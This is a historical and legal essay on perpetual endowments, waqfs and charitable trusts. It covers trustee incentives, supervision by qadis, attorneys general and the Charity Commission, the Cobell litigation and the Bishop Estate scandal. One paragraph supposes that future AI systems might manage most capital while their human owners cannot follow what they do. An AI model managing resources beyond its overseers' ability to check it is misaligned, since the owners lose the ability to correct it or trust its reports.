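# Perpetual endowments, trusts and waqfs: how property managed for absent beneficiaries is kept, diverted and changed

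## What a perpetual endowment is and who takes part in it

A perpetual endowment is property that a giver sets aside so that its income pays for a stated purpose, usually without a time limit. The giver hands control to a manager, who must use the property for someone else's benefit. Persians and Romans financed temples in this way. Muslims have founded endowments called waqfs since about the eighth century, and medieval Christians endowed churches, monasteries and colleges. Today, endowments partly fund universities and charitable foundations. The beneficiaries have often been people who could not watch over the manager because they were poor, far apart or not yet born.

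In 1552 Haseki Hurrem, the wife of the Ottoman sultan Süleyman the Magnificent, founded a charitable complex in Jerusalem with a soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels for pilgrims and wayfarers. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, by the economist Timur Kuran (2001), lists the property that paid for it: 26 entire villages, several shops, a covered bazaar, two soap plants, 11 flour mills and two bathhouses in Palestine and Lebanon. The founding deed is 49 pages long and, according to AramcoWorld's *Five Centuries of Jerusalem Soup*, describes the buildings, how they must be run and maintained, and where the revenue comes from. The income funded the kitchen for centuries after Hurrem's death. Jerusalem Story, a website about the city, describes the endowment as approaching its 500th anniversary.

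A perpetual endowment usually involves four parties. The founder, whom lawyers also call the donor or settlor, gives the property and writes the instructions. The trustee, called the mutawalli in a waqf, controls the property and must use it for someone else. The beneficiary is the person or group for whom the trustee holds it. In Jerusalem, the beneficiaries were the people who ate at the kitchen or slept in the hostels. A supervisor checks the trustee and settles disputes. For waqfs this was the qadi, the Islamic judge; elsewhere it has been a bishop or a public official. One person could fill more than one role, since the founder of a waqf could become its first mutawalli, draw a salary and hire relatives. Kuran also counts the employees as participants, and the state, because rulers put pressure on judges and mutawallis.

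Founders often described the beneficiaries loosely, which left others to decide who qualified. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024) report in *Keeping while Giving* that at one Ottoman public kitchen, the deed's phrase "the poor and the humble, the weak and the needy" came to include high local officials.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the term principal-agent problem for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot see everything they do. Company shareholders have this problem too, but a shareholder who distrusts the directors can vote to dismiss them or sell the shares. If enough shareholders sell, the low price may attract someone who buys the company and replaces its managers.

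An endowment offers the people concerned almost none of this. The founder knew best what the money was for, but is dead and can neither correct nor dismiss the trustee. The beneficiary has no share to sell and no vote. Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, describes a mutawalli who answered to the founder alone, with the courts judging whether he had carried out the founder's wishes. Beneficiaries had no right to ask for different services, so a mutawalli could be faithful to the founder and still be of little use to them. If the waqf ran a school, for example, he did not have to teach the pupils to read by any particular age or please their parents.

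The trustee's pay could make matters worse. Some mutawallis drew a fixed salary, some took a share of the income (10 to 15 percent was normal in family waqfs), and some kept whatever remained after the founder's prescribed expenses. Suppose a waqf that funds a soup kitchen earns 1,000 coins a year. A mutawalli paid a tenth of the income receives 100 coins however much soup he serves, and gains by raising the rents. A mutawalli who keeps the remainder gains a coin for every coin he saves on soup. Kuran observes that letting mutawallis keep the remainder encouraged them to interpret their social obligations narrowly.

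Lawyers disagree about how well the economists' model fits trusts. The Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff has proposed that trust law should aim to maximise wealth and to reduce the losses that arise when the interests of principal and agent diverge. In *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, Tritt objects that Sitkoff assumes this divergence, and that his economic principles may conflict with the donor's specific wishes. The objection is persuasive where the founder had aims that can't be measured in money, such as prayer or the upkeep of one particular building. It offers beneficiaries less reassurance, because even a well-meaning trustee can make mistakes, and the people harmed by them still cannot remove him. Klick and Sitkoff describe their 2008 paper, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, as the first empirical analysis of agency costs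 in a charitable trust.

### The legal forms

To create a waqf, an owner declared, usually in writing, that a property was set aside forever for a named purpose. The founder appointed the first mutawalli, or manager, and usually set a rule for choosing later ones. A qadi, or judge, ratified the deed and recorded it. It became customary for founders then to sue for changes to their own deeds, so that the court's refusal would set a precedent. From then on nobody could sell, pawn or bequeath the property, and its purpose and management had to stay as the founder had fixed them, a rule Kuran calls static perpetuity. The qadi could dismiss a mutawalli for shirking or embezzlement, and chose a new one if the founder's rule produced no successor. A waqf was not a legal person, so the mutawalli went to court in his own name.

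A charitable waqf spent its income on a broad group such as a neighbourhood or the poor, while a family waqf spent it mainly on the founder's kin. In a family waqf described by Muller (2008), a citizen of Hebron endowed a house in Jerusalem in February 1358 for himself, his children and their descendants, and a judge confirmed the deed less than a month later. The same law governed both types, and many waqfs mixed the two purposes. The historian Bahaeddin Yediyıldız, whose figures Kuran reports, found that 7 percent of the waqfs registered in the eighteenth century served only the founder's family, 75 percent were family waqfs that also spent significant sums on outsiders, and 18 percent were strictly charitable.

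In newer work, Adıgüzel and Kuran drew 2,394 deeds from Istanbul's records for 1453 to 1923, leaving out the waqfs of sultans, their families and their top officials, which made up less than 3 percent of the total. They found that the remaining founders used waqfs mainly to shelter wealth and to pay for prayers for themselves and their kin, and seldom provided for the poor. They fault Yediyıldız's work for not using modern sampling methods, so their result deserves more weight, at least for Istanbul. It also means that Hurrem's soup kitchen was not typical of waqfs.

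In English-derived law, a founder can dedicate property to a public purpose through a charitable trust. The trustees become the property's legal owners but must spend it on the founder's stated purpose. Charitable trusts may last forever, while private trusts have traditionally had to end within a limited period. Brody explains in *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty* that American trustees must keep to the donor's conditions, but the donor's legal rights traditionally end with the gift, and only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, may sue to enforce those conditions. If the purpose fails, a court can redirect the trust to a similar purpose under the doctrine of cy-près, a power that judges have used sparingly. Founders can also give their trustees more freedom. When Simon Guggenheim set up a foundation in memory of his son in 1925, he wrote that the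 trustees might change or disregard his policies if at some distant time that seemed wisest.

Medieval Christians endowed offices and communities as well as purposes. A donor might give land to support a parish priest, who took its income while he held the post, or give it to a monastery in return for perpetual prayers. In England a patron, often the donor's heir, proposed the priest and the bishop admitted him. Monks commonly elected their own abbot, and a bishop or the religious order inspected the house. Kuran notes that Byzantine philanthropic foundations usually belonged to a church or monastery and came under church control, whereas people outside the religious establishment often founded and ran waqfs.

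The legal scholar Monica Gaudiosi, whom Kuran quotes, judged that the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, would have passed as a waqf deed if their author had written them in Arabic. Merton began as an unincorporated trust. A modern college or foundation is usually a corporation, a legal person that owns its property outright and acts through a board. A gift to such a body for its general purposes creates no trust, according to the summary of American trust law that Katz cites. If a gift has conditions, they still bind the board. In England, the founder of a charitable corporation could also reserve the exclusive right to judge whether its members were keeping his rules, either for himself or for a "visitor" he appointed, but American donors have no such right.

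| Form | Who owns the property | Who appoints the manager | Who supervises | Can the purpose change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable waqf | No person; jurists commonly regarded it as God's | The founder, then the founder's rule of succession, failing that the qadi | The qadi | Only as the deed allows; if the purpose fails, the income goes to the poor |
| Family waqf | As above | As above, often from among the founder's kin | The qadi, usually less closely | As above; if the family dies out, the income goes to the poor |
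| Charitable trust | The trustees, on behalf of the purpose | The founder, then the terms of the trust or a court | The attorney general, through the courts | Through a court, under cy-près |
| Endowed church office or monastery | The office or the religious house | Patron and bishop, or the monks | The bishop or the order | With the consent of church authorities |
| Incorporated college or foundation | The corporation | The board, under its charter | The attorney general (US); in England often a visitor | The board may redirect free funds; conditional gifts generally need the donor's consent or a court |

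### How a beneficiary can be absent

An absent beneficiary is one who cannot supervise the trustee, in some cases because they have not yet been born. The Hebron founder's great-grandchildren had an interest in the house in 1358, but someone else had to represent them, and the living relatives who might have represented them stood to gain from spending more in their own lifetimes.

Other beneficiaries are alive but scattered. A pilgrim who slept two nights in a Jerusalem hostel had little reason to go to court over its accounts and no easy way to find the other guests. The users of a neighbourhood fountain or the students of a college were better placed to act together, since they met every day. Kuran regards every such group as potentially capable of collective action and is puzzled that they so rarely took it.

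Part of his explanation is that they were uninformed. Nobody except the courts, not even a waqf's own staff, was entitled to know its assets, income, expenses or quality of service. People in this position may live next door to the trustee and still be unable to tell whether money is short because of a bad harvest or theft.

Finally, a beneficiary may be legally powerless. Students might learn how a college had misused a scholarship fund and still lack standing, the legal right to bring the complaint to court. Publishing the accounts would not help them. A right to sue would do little for the pilgrim who never sees any accounts, and neither reform would let the unborn act for themselves. Many beneficiaries are absent in more than one of these ways.

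Some people expect a future in which AI systems manage most of the world's capital, while humans own it and live on the income but cannot follow what the systems do. These owners would be in much the same position as an uninformed beneficiary, with a legal claim to income and little means of checking the manager. Neither Kuran nor Brody makes this comparison.

### The scale of endowed property

Kuran, citing Yediyıldız, reports that about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs were in operation near the end of the eighteenth century, with a combined income equal to roughly a third of the state's total revenue. In a later paper he cites the same page of Yediyıldız for 26.8 percent of the tax revenue of Anatolia (the Asian part of modern Turkey) in the seventeenth century. These may be one finding measured against different totals, since an income equal to a third of the state's revenue is a quarter of the two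 combined, but the dates differ by a century. Adıgüzel and Kuran put the number of waqfs that Ottoman subjects ever founded at more than 70,000. That total includes waqfs founded after 1800, so subtracting the 20,000 from it does not give the number that had failed.

The figures for land are less reliable. Kuran wrote in 2001 that waqfs owned three-quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923. The table in his 2013 paper gives the same fraction for all landed property in 1800, but its source is a set of official opinions and reports that a writer collected in 1853, not a survey. For Egypt, he gives half of the land in 1517, from an Ottoman land survey, and an eighth of the cultivated soil around 1923. Both may be right, since they are four centuries apart. For Algeria, he gives half of the agricultural land in the mid-nineteenth century, but the French survey in his 2013 table counted buildings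 in the city of Algiers in 1830, so it is weak evidence about farmland.

Statistical samples are more reliable. They put the waqfs' share of Anatolian tax revenue at 27 percent in the 1530s, almost the same in the seventeenth century, and 15.8 percent in the nineteenth, after the state had begun to nationalise them. Real estate supplied about half of the treasury's tax revenue, so Kuran infers that before the nineteenth century waqfs took at least half of all revenue from land and buildings (27 divided by 50 is 54 percent). This inference holds only if nearly all of the waqfs' share came from real estate. Adıgüzel and Kuran give a more cautious estimate for around 1800, a quarter to a third of all real estate in many parts of the region, which is probably safer to use.

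Modern endowments keep better accounts. In the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, an annual American survey, 657 colleges, universities and related foundations reported $944.3 billion in endowment assets on 30 June 2025. They had withdrawn $33.4 billion over the preceding year, and nearly half of the spending went to student aid. The total omits institutions that did not respond, as well as museums, hospitals and grant-making foundations. It also includes money that boards have chosen to save and can later decide to spend. This money is not legally perpetual, because only a donor can impose a binding rule against spending the capital. In a 1996 survey that Brody cites, 61.4 percent of university endowment money was perpetual in this strict sense. If that proportion still held, about $580 billion of the 2025 total would be perpetual.

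## Who supervises the trustees when the beneficiaries cannot

Suppose a trustee carelessly loses $1 million of an endowment's money, leaving each of its 10,000 beneficiaries $100 worse off. If a lawsuit to recover the money costs $50,000, the beneficiaries as a group would get back twenty times what they spent, but one who sued alone and won would recover $100 and lose $49,900 overall. Contributions of $5 each would pay for the suit, but somebody would first have to find all the beneficiaries, and each would do better to let the others pay.

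Beneficiaries in smaller groups have more reason to sue. With the same loss and costs, a beneficiary who was certain to win would break even by suing alone if 20 people shared the money, and one with a 50% chance of winning would break even if ten did. With 10,000 beneficiaries, the trustee would have to lose $500 million before any one of them had a financial reason to sue. A family trust can therefore often rely on its beneficiaries to watch the trustee, while a fund for the poor of a large city needs someone else to do it.

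### Who may sue

Members of the public who might benefit from a charitable trust usually cannot sue, even at their own expense. According to Brody (2004), in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, the attorney general can sue, and so can a co-trustee or a person with a "special interest" in the trust. To decide who has such an interest, judges consider how extraordinary the trustees' acts are, whether there was fraud, whether the attorney general is available and effective, and who the beneficiaries are (Leslie 2012, *Time to Sever the Dead Hand*). Under that test, the residents of a small almshouse probably have a better chance of being allowed to sue than someone who might one day apply for a scholarship.

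Donors usually lack standing too. A donor can reserve a right to take the property back if the charity breaks a condition, but this may forfeit the tax deduction, so few do it.

The argument for the rule is that a charity's purpose may affect thousands of people, any of whom could harass the trustees over a decision they disliked, while the charity paid its lawyers with money meant for the beneficiaries. Two cases that Leslie describes lend this some support. In 2002 the children of a couple who had given Princeton $35 million to train students for government service sued the university, and the parties ran up more than $80 million in legal fees over six years before they settled. In the other case, Fisk University, which was close to insolvency, wanted to sell two paintings from a collection that the artist Georgia O'Keeffe had given it on condition that it never sell any. A judge let the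 Georgia O'Keeffe Museum, which had inherited from her estate, oppose the sale as her successor. The museum then negotiated to drop its objection to the sale of one painting in return for buying the other for $7.5 million, which Leslie considers a deep discount. Both challenges came from the donor's side, however, so they are weak evidence about how beneficiaries would behave.

The rule works badly when the attorney general does nothing or has a conflict of interest. In one Georgia case that Brody describes, the donors of a university chair asked to sue because the attorney general was also the lawyer for the university's governing board. The court refused, saying that the state could appoint a special assistant attorney general. In 2001, however, a majority of a New York court let a donor's widow sue on behalf of his estate over a hospital's new use for his $10 million gift, which he had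 made for the treatment of alcoholism. Two successive attorneys general had dropped the dispute. The dissent objected that an estate with no interest in the gift could now override the attorney general's judgement about how to handle such cases.

Reformers have mostly proposed giving donors the right to enforce their gifts. The Uniform Trust Code, a statute drafted in 2000 for states to adopt, allows the founder of a charitable trust to sue to enforce it. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) reports that thirty states had enacted the code. Leslie suggests letting donors and their heirs enforce restrictions on gifts, in exchange for having those restrictions expire after a set period. Either reform would add a plaintiff who knows the gift and may have the money to sue. But a perpetual endowment is meant to outlive its founder by centuries,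 and neither reform gives the beneficiaries themselves the right to sue.

### The substitutes for a watchful beneficiary

The qadi could see a waqf's accounts and replace its mutawalli, but he did not always have a strong reason to use these powers. He owed his post to a ruler who might have wanted the mutawalli left alone, and because the accounts were secret, others could not easily notice when the qadi neglected the work. In modern India, state waqf boards do much of this job. A mutawalli must send accounts to the board, which can have them audited and can remove him. A levy on waqf income helps fund the boards, so they have a reason to make sure that mutawallis report all of that income, but less reason to care how well the money serves the poor.

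A medieval bishop who inspected a religious house could question its members and discipline its head. He was answerable for the religious life of his diocese, but he belonged to the same church as the people he inspected and shared its interest in avoiding scandal. A recent English example concerns the protection of people rather than money. The Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes allegations about the behaviour of a bishop of Liverpool, who resigned but denied wrongdoing. Trustees of two diocesan charities knew of the allegations but did not take the steps needed for their full boards to consider the risks. The Commission, an outside body, gave both charities official warnings.

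College visitors were often bishops, judges or the monarch, with little personal stake in the college, and they usually waited for a member to bring a dispute. This helped fellows in dispute with each other more than it helped the poor scholars whom a college had failed to admit.

In the United States, supervising trustees falls mainly to the state attorneys general. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by state and federal officials, explains that attorneys general can investigate a charity, recover money, and ask a court to remove trustees or dissolve the organisation. Their cases range from the theft of about $9,000 from a school volleyball club in Ohio to the restructuring of OpenAI. Sometimes a legal opinion is enough to protect charitable property. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, its creditors wanted the city museum's art, then valued at around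 $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued an opinion that the collection was held in charitable trust, and the bankruptcy court concluded that this position would almost certainly prevail.

How much an attorney general knows about charities depends on what they must file. Forty states and the District of Columbia require some registration or reporting by charities or their fundraisers, but where a trust need not register, the attorney general may not know it exists. Attorneys general may also have little reason to act. Most are elected, and Leslie notes that charity work competes with fighting crime for their budgets and that their political interests may conflict with their duty to the donor. The charity cases that reach them tend to involve self-dealing or gross incompetence, so a trustee who quietly ignores the terms of a gift has less to fear.

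England and Wales have a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, which receives annual returns and reports of serious incidents from charities. It can open formal inquiries, and in 2025-26 it used its powers to issue official warnings 44 times and to disqualify trustees 25 times. Its legal objectives include making charities more accountable to their beneficiaries, and it reports to Parliament, so it has a more secure reason to act than an elected official does. Its chair, Julia Unwin, has warned that some people try to use the regulator against charities whose work they dislike. People whom standing rules prevent from harassing a charity in court can therefore harass it through complaints to the regulator, although a complaint costs the charity less than a lawsuit.

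The Charity Commission can get results just by asking. Some local authorities in England and Wales are trustees of recreation grounds, concert halls and public gardens, and the Commission found that some appeared to have forgotten that these were charitable property. In November 2024, 404 charities run by local authorities were behind with their financial reports. After a campaign of letters and briefings, the number fell to 186 by December 2025.

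Auditors see the books directly, but they cannot order a trustee to do anything, and the trustees usually choose and pay them. English law requires them to report serious concerns to the Charity Commission, whose *Casework and registrations data* record 410 such reports from auditors and independent examiners in the year to June 2025. Lott and colleagues found that only 22 US states required charities to file independently audited accounts, and most of those did so only above a revenue threshold, commonly between $500,000 and $1 million.

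Much enforcement starts with journalists, although they have no power to demand documents or give orders and work from public filings and what insiders tell them. Leslie cites a 1999 study by the law professor Susan Gary, who found that even the states with active charity divisions mostly acted on complaints from whistleblowers or the press. In 1997, for example, a newspaper essay led to the investigation of Hawaii's Bishop Estate, a charitable trust that funds schools. Journalists act because a scandal makes a good story, so they are less likely to cover dull but costly failures, such as decades of poor investment returns.

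### How many people are watching

The best American count of charity supervisors comes from a survey in 2013 and 2014, in which Lott and colleagues found about 355 lawyers and other staff overseeing charities in 48 states and other jurisdictions. Thirty-one percent of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post, and just over half had fewer than three. Atkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that state resources had remained largely static while the number of charities grew. More than 300,000 new charities gained tax-exempt status from 2020 to 2023, or about 845 for each of the 355 staff counted in the survey.

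Federal tax officials add little supervision. They examine fewer than 1 percent of tax-exempt organisations each year, and since 2014 they have let small charities apply for tax exemption on a short form. In a study that Atkins and colleagues cite, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog within the tax authority, found that 26 to 46 percent of the organisations approved through this form from 2015 to 2019 did not qualify.

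The English figures are somewhat better. On 31 March 2026 the Charity Commission had 435 staff, not counting board members, for 171,112 registered charities, or one for every 393. Its budget of £33.4 million came to about £195 per charity. It opened 69 formal inquiries during the year, one for roughly every 2,500 charities, down from 112 the year before. The law firm Stone King (2026) attributes the earlier peak to a batch of inquiries into charities that had repeatedly failed to file accounts, so the fall does not show that the regulator has become more lenient.

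Demand is growing faster than the Charity Commission can meet it. Its staff closed 87 cases each in 2025-26, up from 55 two years earlier, but its figures show that open cases about possible wrongdoing rose by a third between June 2025 and March 2026, from 1,367 to 1,833. In January 2026 the Commission announced that it would recruit 80 more people. Even then, each member of staff would have more than 300 charities to watch, so the Commission will still depend on others to tell it which ones to investigate.

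### Cobell: beneficiaries known by name

In the Cobell litigation, the trustee was the United States government and the beneficiaries were Native Americans with accounts in their own names. Unlike a charity's beneficiaries, the account holders each had a personal claim to the income from particular land. They could therefore go to court, but the case still took 16 years to reach a final settlement.

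The trust grew out of the General Allotment Act of 1887, through which the government broke up tribal reservations into parcels for individual households. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out the history in *Cobell v. Norton* (2001). The government kept control of each parcel as trustee, at first for 25 years. By 1934, when Congress extended the arrangement indefinitely, about 90 million acres, two-thirds of all Indian land, had passed out of Indian ownership. Some 11 million acres remained in trust for individuals, who could not sell or lease their land without official approval. Officials collected the income from grazing, timber, oil and gas, and had to pay it to the owners through Individual Indian Money accounts.

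By the 1990s the Department of the Interior, which ran the trust with the Treasury, had more than 300,000 accounts on its system but did not know how many there should have been or what they should have contained. It lacked current addresses for over 46,000 of them. The Treasury had allowed documents more than six years and seven months old to be destroyed. Each generation of heirs divided the parcels further, which made the work harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012), 58,000 tracts contained over 1.4 million separate interests, an average of 24 per tract.

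The government's own auditors had condemned the accounts for about twenty years. Congress began holding hearings in 1988, and the department repeatedly promised reforms that made little difference. A study it commissioned estimated that reconciling the accounts would cost over $200 million and that the results would still be only about 85 percent reliable. In 1994 Congress passed a law that spelled out the government's duties to keep proper accounts and report balances. Two years later Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, sued with four others on behalf of all the account holders to make the government account for the money.

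The first judge, Royce Lamberth of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, held two cabinet secretaries in contempt in 1999 for failing to comply with his orders. After a six-week trial that year, he ruled in *Cobell v. Babbitt* that the government was in breach of trust. He wrote that tens of thousands of people might have been receiving the wrong amounts, but nobody could tell whether they were. The appeals court largely upheld his ruling in 2001.

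The plaintiffs won but did not get the accounts. In September 2003 Lamberth ordered a full historical accounting. A month later Congress, fearing that it could cost more than $6 billion, suspended any duty to carry it out until the end of 2004. Lamberth issued a new order when the suspension expired, but the appeals court struck it down and in 2006 removed him from the case for bias against the department. His successor concluded in January 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was providing, and turned to compensation instead.

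The department admitted that it had posted to individual accounts only 77 percent of the money it had collected. The account holders claimed a shortfall of $3.6 billion, plus about $43 billion for the benefit the government had gained from holding the money. The government replied that much of the alleged shortfall belonged to tribes and other parties. The judge adopted the government's statistical model, chose the model's estimate that most favoured the account holders, and awarded $455.6 million. In 2009 the appeals court set this award aside too and told him to obtain the best accounting that the limited funds would buy.

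The parties settled that December for $3.4 billion. About $1.4 billion went to the account holders and the costs of the case. Account holders received $1,000 each in place of an accounting, and those who also qualified for compensation for mismanagement received at least $500 more. The other $2 billion was mainly for buying up the fragmented interests in land. Cobell said the total was significantly less than people were owed, but that the class was shrinking every day as elders died (JURIST, *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement*, 2009). The plaintiffs had rejected an offer of $7 billion two years before the settlement. Congress approved the settlement in 2010, and it became final in November 2012, a year after Cobell died.

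The lawsuit got further than years of audits and hearings because the account holders had standing and the 1994 law made their claim much stronger. An early version of the bill would have required accounts only for the future, but Congress dropped that limit, and the courts read the final law as recognising existing duties that reached back to 1938. The court also had to determine that the government had waived its immunity from being sued, a defence that a private trustee does not have.

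Someone also had to pay for the suit. The 2008 award came to about $1,500 for each of the 300,000 accounts, far too little for anyone to sue alone. A class action let five people claim on behalf of everyone. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Elouise Cobell, et al v. Sally Jewell, et al* (2015), Cobell said she had spent $390,000 of her own money, and the plaintiffs claimed a further $10.5 million for costs that other organisations had paid. The district court awarded $99 million for the lawyers' fees and expenses and $2 million to Cobell, from which she had to cover her own costs. When she sued in 1996, she had no assurance of recovering any of those costs.

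## How trustees turn an endowment to their own benefit

Trustee capture is the use of an endowment's income or power to benefit the people who run it. Some trustees have used endowments to enrich themselves, their relatives or their friends. Capture includes theft, but much of it is lawful or hard to distinguish from ordinary management. The Cobell case was different because the officials lost track of other people's money, and the account holders could win without proving that anyone had pocketed it.

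### Pay and jobs

Pay is the easiest benefit for a trustee to defend, because managing property is work and many founders expected to pay for it. If the founder's deed or local custom allowed the payment, the qadi had no breach to punish, and Kuran notes that custom could allow a mutawalli more than the usual 10 to 15 percent of the waqf's income. A mutawalli paid a percentage can also earn more without doing more work. If the waqf's rents double because the town has grown, his pay doubles too, even if he collects from the same tenants.

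A mutawalli could also keep the surplus legally. If the deed told him to feed the poor but did not fix the amount, he could serve thinner soup and keep the money he saved.

Founders also used waqfs to give jobs to people they favoured. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, founders of some large waqfs in Turkey and Egypt reserved major posts for slaves they had freed and those slaves' descendants, sometimes at the expense of the founders' own heirs. A job is harder to challenge than a gift because the person appointed usually does some work, the salary appears in the accounts as an ordinary expense, and an outsider can't easily show that the post was unnecessary. Founders also found ways to keep control of the property themselves. The Maliki school of Islamic law did not let the founder of a family waqf be one of its first beneficiaries, but founders routinely got round this by endowing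 property for a young child and controlling it on the child's behalf.

### Deals and leases

A trustee deals with himself when he is on both sides of a transaction, for example when he buys land from the endowment he runs. Trust law generally forbids this, but a bad price can be hard to prove. Suppose honest valuers could value a plot anywhere from 80,000 to 120,000 coins. A trustee who buys it for 80,000 can produce a valuation to support the price, and the endowment may have lost 40,000. He can also buy through a relative, or leave the room while colleagues who expect the same favour approve the sale. Some mutawallis of cash waqfs, which lent money at interest, borrowed from their own waqfs at a low fixed rate and re-lent the money at a higher one.

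Cheap leases can do as much damage as cheap sales, and mutawallis who had no power to sell could still grant them. In the Ottoman Empire, "double rent" leases were common. The tenant paid a lump sum close to the property's value, followed by a small yearly rent, and could usually pass the lease on to his children. If a fire destroyed a waqf's shops, such a lease was often the mutawalli's only way to raise the money to rebuild them. Kuran cites evidence that in sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, waqfs could let unproductive property cheaply and for long enough that tenants would improve it.

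English colleges, bishops and cathedral chapters let land at an old, low rent for 21 years or for "three lives", meaning until the last of three named people had died. They charged a large fee, called a fine, to grant or renew the lease. The bishop or college fellows then in office commonly kept the fine as income, while their successors got the low rent. From 1571 Parliament limited most college and cathedral leases to these lengths, but renewals could keep the rent the same for much longer.

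A manager might, for example, lease out a house for 90 years at a fixed rent of 200 coins a year, when it would otherwise let for 1,000, in return for a lump sum. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the rent will end at about 17 percent of its starting value (1/1.02^90), so the last payment will buy what 34 coins bought at the start. If market rents keep up with prices, the house would by then let for about 5,900 coins a year, while the endowment would still receive 200.

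A tenant who wanted to earn 5 percent a year after inflation could pay up to about 17,000 coins for this lease. If the manager invests all of that for the endowment, his successors may be no worse off, but if he and his colleagues spend it, they have taken most of the house's income for the next 90 years. He can also sell the lease to a friend for 10,000 coins, which amounts to a gift of about 7,000. The 10,000 coins appear in that year's accounts as an unusually large receipt, and the manager may get credit for it.

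Parliament partly remedied this in 1576 by requiring colleges at Oxford and Cambridge to take at least a third of their rent in grain, or in money at the current price of grain. Two centuries later Adam Smith, citing the jurist William Blackstone, wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that this third was bringing in nearly twice as much as the other two-thirds. The money rents had therefore lost about three-quarters of their value in grain. Inflation of 0.7 percent a year would have caused this loss.

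### Choosing the next trustee

Founders often kept the post of mutawalli in their own families, and many modern boards fill their own vacancies. These arrangements make sense because the people already running an endowment know what the work requires. But they also let trustees keep out anyone likely to expose them. A new trustee can see the accounts and, in a charitable trust, is one of the few people with standing to sue. Trustees who pass over a candidate for this reason break no obvious rule, and their motive is hard to prove.

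### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, the last descendant of the Hawaiian king Kamehameha the Great, wrote her will in 1883, when the native Hawaiian population had fallen to about 44,000 from an estimated 300,000 or more a century earlier. She left most of her property, including 375,569 acres of land, to trustees who were to build and run two schools, now combined as the Kamehameha Schools (Brandt, King and colleagues 1999, *Renewed Trust*). She wanted five trustees, asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to fill vacancies, and gave no instructions about the trustees' pay. She also told them to publish their assets and spending in a Honolulu newspaper every year, but by 1999 they had not done so for many years.

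By the 1990s the trust, known as the Bishop Estate, was worth billions of dollars, and a seat on its board was a political prize. On 9 August 1997 the Honolulu Star-Bulletin published *Broken Trust*, an essay by two judges, a priest, a former school principal and a law professor. *Broken Trust* argued that politics had corrupted both the estate and the state Supreme Court (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997). Hawaii's governor chose the justices from a list drawn up by a commission, and the justices chose the trustees. One trustee, Gerard Jervis, had sat on that commission. Two others, Henry Peters and Richard Wong, had helped to choose the commission's members when they led the two houses of the state legislature. The estate had also been before the Supreme Court at least 18 times in 13 years, so the justices had been ruling on cases that involved trustees they had appointed.

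The essay describes how the justices chose one trustee. In 1994 they asked a panel of community leaders for a list of candidates. The panel left out the governor, John Waihee, and when its chair delivered the list, one justice asked, "Where's his name?" The justices rejected all five candidates and eventually chose Jervis, a friend of Waihee's. The authors were not neutral observers. One, Gladys Brandt, had chaired the panel, and another, Walter Heen, had applied for a seat on the Supreme Court. They said their evidence that politics influenced the choice of justices was circumstantial, but it was a matter of record that the justices could appoint trustees and then hear cases involving them.

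State law set the trustees' commission on a sliding scale that ended at 2 percent of all income above $205,000, a modest rate that produced large sums in an estate of this size. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999), the formula would have allowed each trustee up to $1.66 million for the year to June 1998. They took about $1 million each, so they could say they had accepted less than the law allowed. The estate spent $124 million on the schools that year, about 25 times as much as it paid its five trustees. In another Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) report, Peters defended the pay as based on performance.

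The commission was a share of gross revenue, however, so it did not measure performance well. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that later advised the estate, set out the government's complaints in *Assessment of Risks of Litigating Revocation Issues* (1999). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, alleged that the trustees had counted interest on loans to the estate's own subsidiaries as income and had not subtracted the subsidiaries' losses. If the estate lent $100 million at 8 percent to a company it owned, for example, the trustees would earn a commission of $160,000 on the $8 million in interest, although the money had only moved from the company to its owner.

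King and colleagues also described deals in which trustees had a personal interest. In 1989 trustees put more than $2 million of their own money into a Texas gas venture in which the estate was also investing. The estate's stake grew to $85 million, but its lawyer in Texas expected it to recover at most $20 million. A trustee in this position may commit more of the endowment's money to rescue his own. The probate court, which supervised the trust, eventually forbade the trustees to invest in the estate's deals. Later, when the estate sold a golf course to the club's members, Peters was one of the buyers and negotiated for them. He said this was proper because he had withdrawn from the estate's side of the negotiation.

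The estate's money also went to people who could protect the trustees. In early 1998 state legislators were considering three proposals to limit trustees' pay. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1998) reported that one committee chairman had been receiving $4,000 a month from the estate for legal work, which he said he kept separate from his legislative work. In Washington, the estate spent about $1 million on lobbying over a law that would let the IRS tax overpaid trustees personally. Miller & Chevalier, who had seen the estate's internal documents, concluded that the lobbying's main and perhaps only aim was to protect the trustees' control over their own pay.

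A master appointed by the probate court had reviewed the estate's accounts every year. In 1992 and 1993 one master told the trustees to write a long-term plan and to stop using the statutory formula for their pay, but they did neither. Their downfall began with a dispute over the schools. One trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, had taken charge of the schools, and students, parents, alumni and teachers objected to how she ran them. They marched in protest in 1997, and their example prompted the essay "Broken Trust". Three days after it appeared, the governor, by then Ben Cayetano, called for an investigation.

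Several inquiries followed, and their findings are stronger evidence than the essay's claims. A retired judge, Patrick Yim, found that the other trustees had ignored or failed to understand the harm Lindsey was doing. The court's master, Colbert Matsumoto, reported almost $400 million in investment losses and loss reserves between 1991 and 1996. He also found that the trustees had moved about $350 million of income into the estate's capital without authority, so that the schools could not spend it. After a long trial, Judge Bambi Weil found that Lindsey had breached her duties of loyalty and care. Weil also found that the trustees' decision to close community programmes had cut the number of Hawaiians the estate served from about 30,000 in 1992 to 3,200 in 1996.

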